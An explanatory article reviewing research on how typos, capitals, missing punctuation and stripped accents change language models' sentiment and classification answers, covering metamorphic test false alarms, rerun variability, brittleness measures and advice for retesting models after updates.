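Cho and colleagues recommend the capitals test because it had a high failure rate and few false alarms. The human ratings behind VADER support the idea that capitals strengthen a sentiment word. It is less clear that "The CREW on this PLANE was GREAT" expresses more praise than the same sentence with only "GREAT" in capitals, because the emphasis no longer falls on one word.

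The catalogue of 191 relations includes substituting contractions and replacing punctuation, both of which should leave the result unchanged, but Cho and colleagues ran only 36 relations and included neither of these. Their results therefore don't measure how often GPT-4 changes its answer when "don't" becomes "do not" or a full stop is removed.

Testing on SST-2 may also have inflated the models' scores. The dataset has been public since 2013, and Cho and colleagues think the models had probably been trained on the test data. While checking results by hand, they noticed that answers to badly garbled texts were sometimes suspiciously good. A model that has memorised a sentence from a film review can recognise it despite several typos, but this won't help it classify a customer's new tweet.

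### Which failures were real

Cho and colleagues manually checked a sample of failures to find out how many were real. They took up to three failures for each combination of model, task and relation. The paper gives the sample size as 937 in one place and 967 in another. The higher figure fits the method better, since three models and 108 pairs of task and relation allow a maximum of 972. About 62% of the sampled failures were real. The share of false alarms ranged from 0 to 70%, depending on the relation and the task.

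Sampling every combination equally kept the most failure-prone relations from dominating the audit, but it also means that 62% is not an estimate of the real share of all failures in the study. Suppose one relation produced 800 failures, of which 90% were real, and another produced 100, of which 34% were real. Equal samples would give an average of 62%, but the real share of all 900 failures would be about 84%. With other numbers, the real share could equally be below 62%. For the same reason, multiplying the 25% failure rate on sentiment by 0.62 is not a valid way to calculate GPT-4's true error rate.

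Edits to the text were the most common source of false alarms. Some changed too little when the test required a difference, and others changed too much. In a question-answering test, a misspelling turned "capital" into "apitpul", which many readers would not recognise. In sentiment tests, replacing "great" with "superb" may correctly raise the score. Comparing the answers caused less trouble for sentiment than for other tasks, because numbers are easier for a program to compare than sentences.

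Terragni considers the overall false-alarm rate comparable to the rate in metamorphic tests of older language software. The earlier studies the team compared reported rates from 0 to 57%. Language models do not seem to have made the problem worse, but edits can change a text's sentiment regardless of which model classifies it.

Cho and colleagues also reran all 99,099 failed tests nine times. Of these tests, 28% failed in all ten runs and 8% failed only in the original run. The average failure rate in the reruns, calculated from the published distribution, was about 60%. Cho and colleagues concluded that randomness is not a major concern.

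That conclusion is too optimistic for anyone who wants to measure the effect of a typo. The team reran only the failed tests, so it missed tests that passed by chance and might have failed if rerun. Even the relation that makes no edit failed 10% of the time.

A repeated failure also doesn't prove that the model is wrong. Of the real failures, 21% recurred in all ten runs, compared with 46% of the false alarms caused by a bad edit. This makes sense because a model that interprets the edited text correctly will respond to its new meaning every time. Repetition can separate a stable effect from chance, but a person still has to read the text to tell whether the effect is an error.

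### When accuracy hides flips

More recent studies of typos and language models mostly report falls in accuracy rather than the number of predictions that flipped. As with BERT's losses on film reviews, a fall in accuracy gives only a lower limit on that number.

Zhao and colleagues tested 18 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families. On English texts, the Gemma models' average score was 56.4 with correct spelling and 57.5 with typos in 10% of the words. The typos very likely made some correct answers wrong, but they probably corrected slightly more, so the harm doesn't show in the average score. With more than two possible answers, a model can also switch from one wrong answer to another, which doesn't affect accuracy.

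Romanou and colleagues use a measure that counts changes in both directions. For each question, let *q* be the share of versions that the model answers correctly. The variation in correctness then has two parts:

total variance = variance of *q* between questions + average of *q*(1 − *q*)

The last term is zero if every question is always right or always wrong. Its share of the total is what they call brittleness. Suppose a model answers ten questions in two versions each:

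| Questions | Original | Variant | *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | right | right | 1 |
| 1 | right | wrong | 0.5 |
| 1 | wrong | right | 0.5 |

Accuracy is 90% on both versions, so the loss is zero even though two of the ten results changed. The average of *q*(1 − *q*) is 0.05 and the total variance is 0.09, which makes the brittleness 56%. This is a share of the variance, not of the answers, and it is high partly because an accurate model has little total variance.

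In *Brittlebench*, this share was more than 25% for the two commercial models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, and roughly half for most of the open models. Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once, so they describe the figure as an upper limit on the effect of the edits. Some of the variation may be differences that would also appear between repeated runs on the same text.

### Newer models on other tasks

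Sentiment was not among the tasks in *Brittlebench*, which used multiple-choice questions for its main comparison. The word-level edits included typos, missing common words, split or merged words, and extra spaces. For each model, Romanou and colleagues took the edit that did the most damage on each of six sets of questions and averaged the losses:

| Model | Average loss from the most harmful word-level edit |
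|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 points |
| GPT-5, with minimal reasoning | 9.3 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 points |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 points |

Typos alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score on MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, by only about 2%, so the earlier results should not be read as typo results. Having the model reason step by step before answering helped a little, reducing Claude's average loss across three of the most harmful word-level edits from 2.79 points to 2.38.

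The harm from typos also depends on the task. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, typos in 10% of the words barely changed the Qwen models' performance at judging whether one sentence follows from another. On mathematical word problems, the models' accuracy fell from around 40% to around 27% when 70% of the words had typos. Sentiment classification is more like the first task, because the model picks one of a few labels and doesn't have to carry a result through several steps. That gives some reason to expect smaller losses on sentiment, but they still need to be measured.

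Their typos were more realistic than CheckList's. The program is more likely to alter longer words, and it takes wrong letters from neighbouring keys. It swaps two letters only if a touch typist would press them with different hands, because such swaps often happen when one hand gets ahead of the other. It could turn "Thanks" into "Thnaks", but not "Great" into "Graet", since the left hand types every letter of "Great" on an English keyboard. English readers rated an average of 10 out of 15 sentences with these typos as natural, compared with fewer than 5 out of 15 for typos that ignored the keyboard. The models also performed better on the realistic typos, perhaps because their training data contained similar ones. Tests with random swaps may therefore overstate how often real typing mistakes cause errors in a language model.

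Ganesh and colleagues found large differences between models of similar size. They asked the models to sort 500 voice-assistant commands into 60 categories, such as setting an alarm. With typos, accuracy fell by these amounts:

| Model | Loss of accuracy with typos |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.3 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 6.9 points |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 11.7 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 25.9 points |

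Qwen2-7B-Instruct had the highest accuracy on correctly spelt commands, so a team choosing by that accuracy alone would have picked one of the models more sensitive to typos. The results come from a single random set of typos, and another set could change the smaller differences.

Removing punctuation changed accuracy by at most 1.9 points among the 28 models that did reasonably well on the original commands. Converting everything to lower case had no effect on any of them, which suggests that the commands were already in lower case. If so, the test did not measure how the models handle capitals. Counting the texts that each rule altered would show whether this was the case.

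### French reviews with missing accents

Yu and colleagues' French study comes closest to sentiment, because one of its seven tasks is to predict the star rating of an Amazon review, from one to five. They removed apostrophes ("jai" for "j'ai") or accents ("ecole" for "école"), or added typos based on the French keyboard. Each text had a lightly edited version and a more heavily edited one that kept those errors and added more. They tested six Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters.

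The heavier edits lowered accuracy by an average of 0.6 to 1.8 points across all seven tasks. Keyboard typos in about 10% of the words lowered it the most, by 0.9 to 4.0 points. Removing accents from the same share of words did less harm. The averages don't show the effect on star ratings alone. A sentiment tester would also have to decide whether a change from five stars to four counts as a flip, since both ratings are positive.

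Edits most often turned a right answer into a wrong one when the two most likely answers had similar probabilities before the edit. These texts are the language-model equivalent of texts near a classifier's cut-off. A company with access to the probabilities could have a person classify those texts and use the model's answers for the rest.

Probabilities can become less reliable even when they barely change. Among the answers to which Qwen3-14B gave a probability between 0.4 and 0.5, 51% were correct for the original texts but only 34% for the heavily edited ones. The average probability was about 0.46 in both groups. A test that compares probabilities within a tolerance could miss this loss of reliability, because detecting it requires correct labels.

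Correcting the text before classification recovered some of the lost accuracy. Yu and colleagues used LanguageTool, a grammar and spelling checker, and gained between 0.2 and 0.9 points on the more heavily edited texts. For a model that loses little to typos, such a small gain may not justify the risk that the checker will change names and slang.

### Testing a model that keeps changing

None of these results can replace a test of the model a company uses. GPT-4's failure rates come from a version released in 2023, and Claude Opus 4.5's losses were measured on exam questions. An airline cannot use either to predict how often a model released in 2026 will change the label of a misspelt complaint.

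Terragni suggests choosing five to ten relations that suit the application and rerunning them whenever the model, the prompt or the setting changes. A rise in the failure rate is a warning. For a sentiment classifier, the set could include one typo, an added handle, a missing final full stop and an expanded contraction.

Each round also needs its own baseline from repeated runs on identical texts. Suppose the failure rate for typos rises from 5% to 8% after an update, while the rate for identical texts rises from 2% to 5%. The typo effect is still about 3 points, so the increase probably comes from the new model's answers varying more from run to run. Lowering the temperature or taking the most common label from several runs might reduce that variation, but correcting customers' spelling would not.
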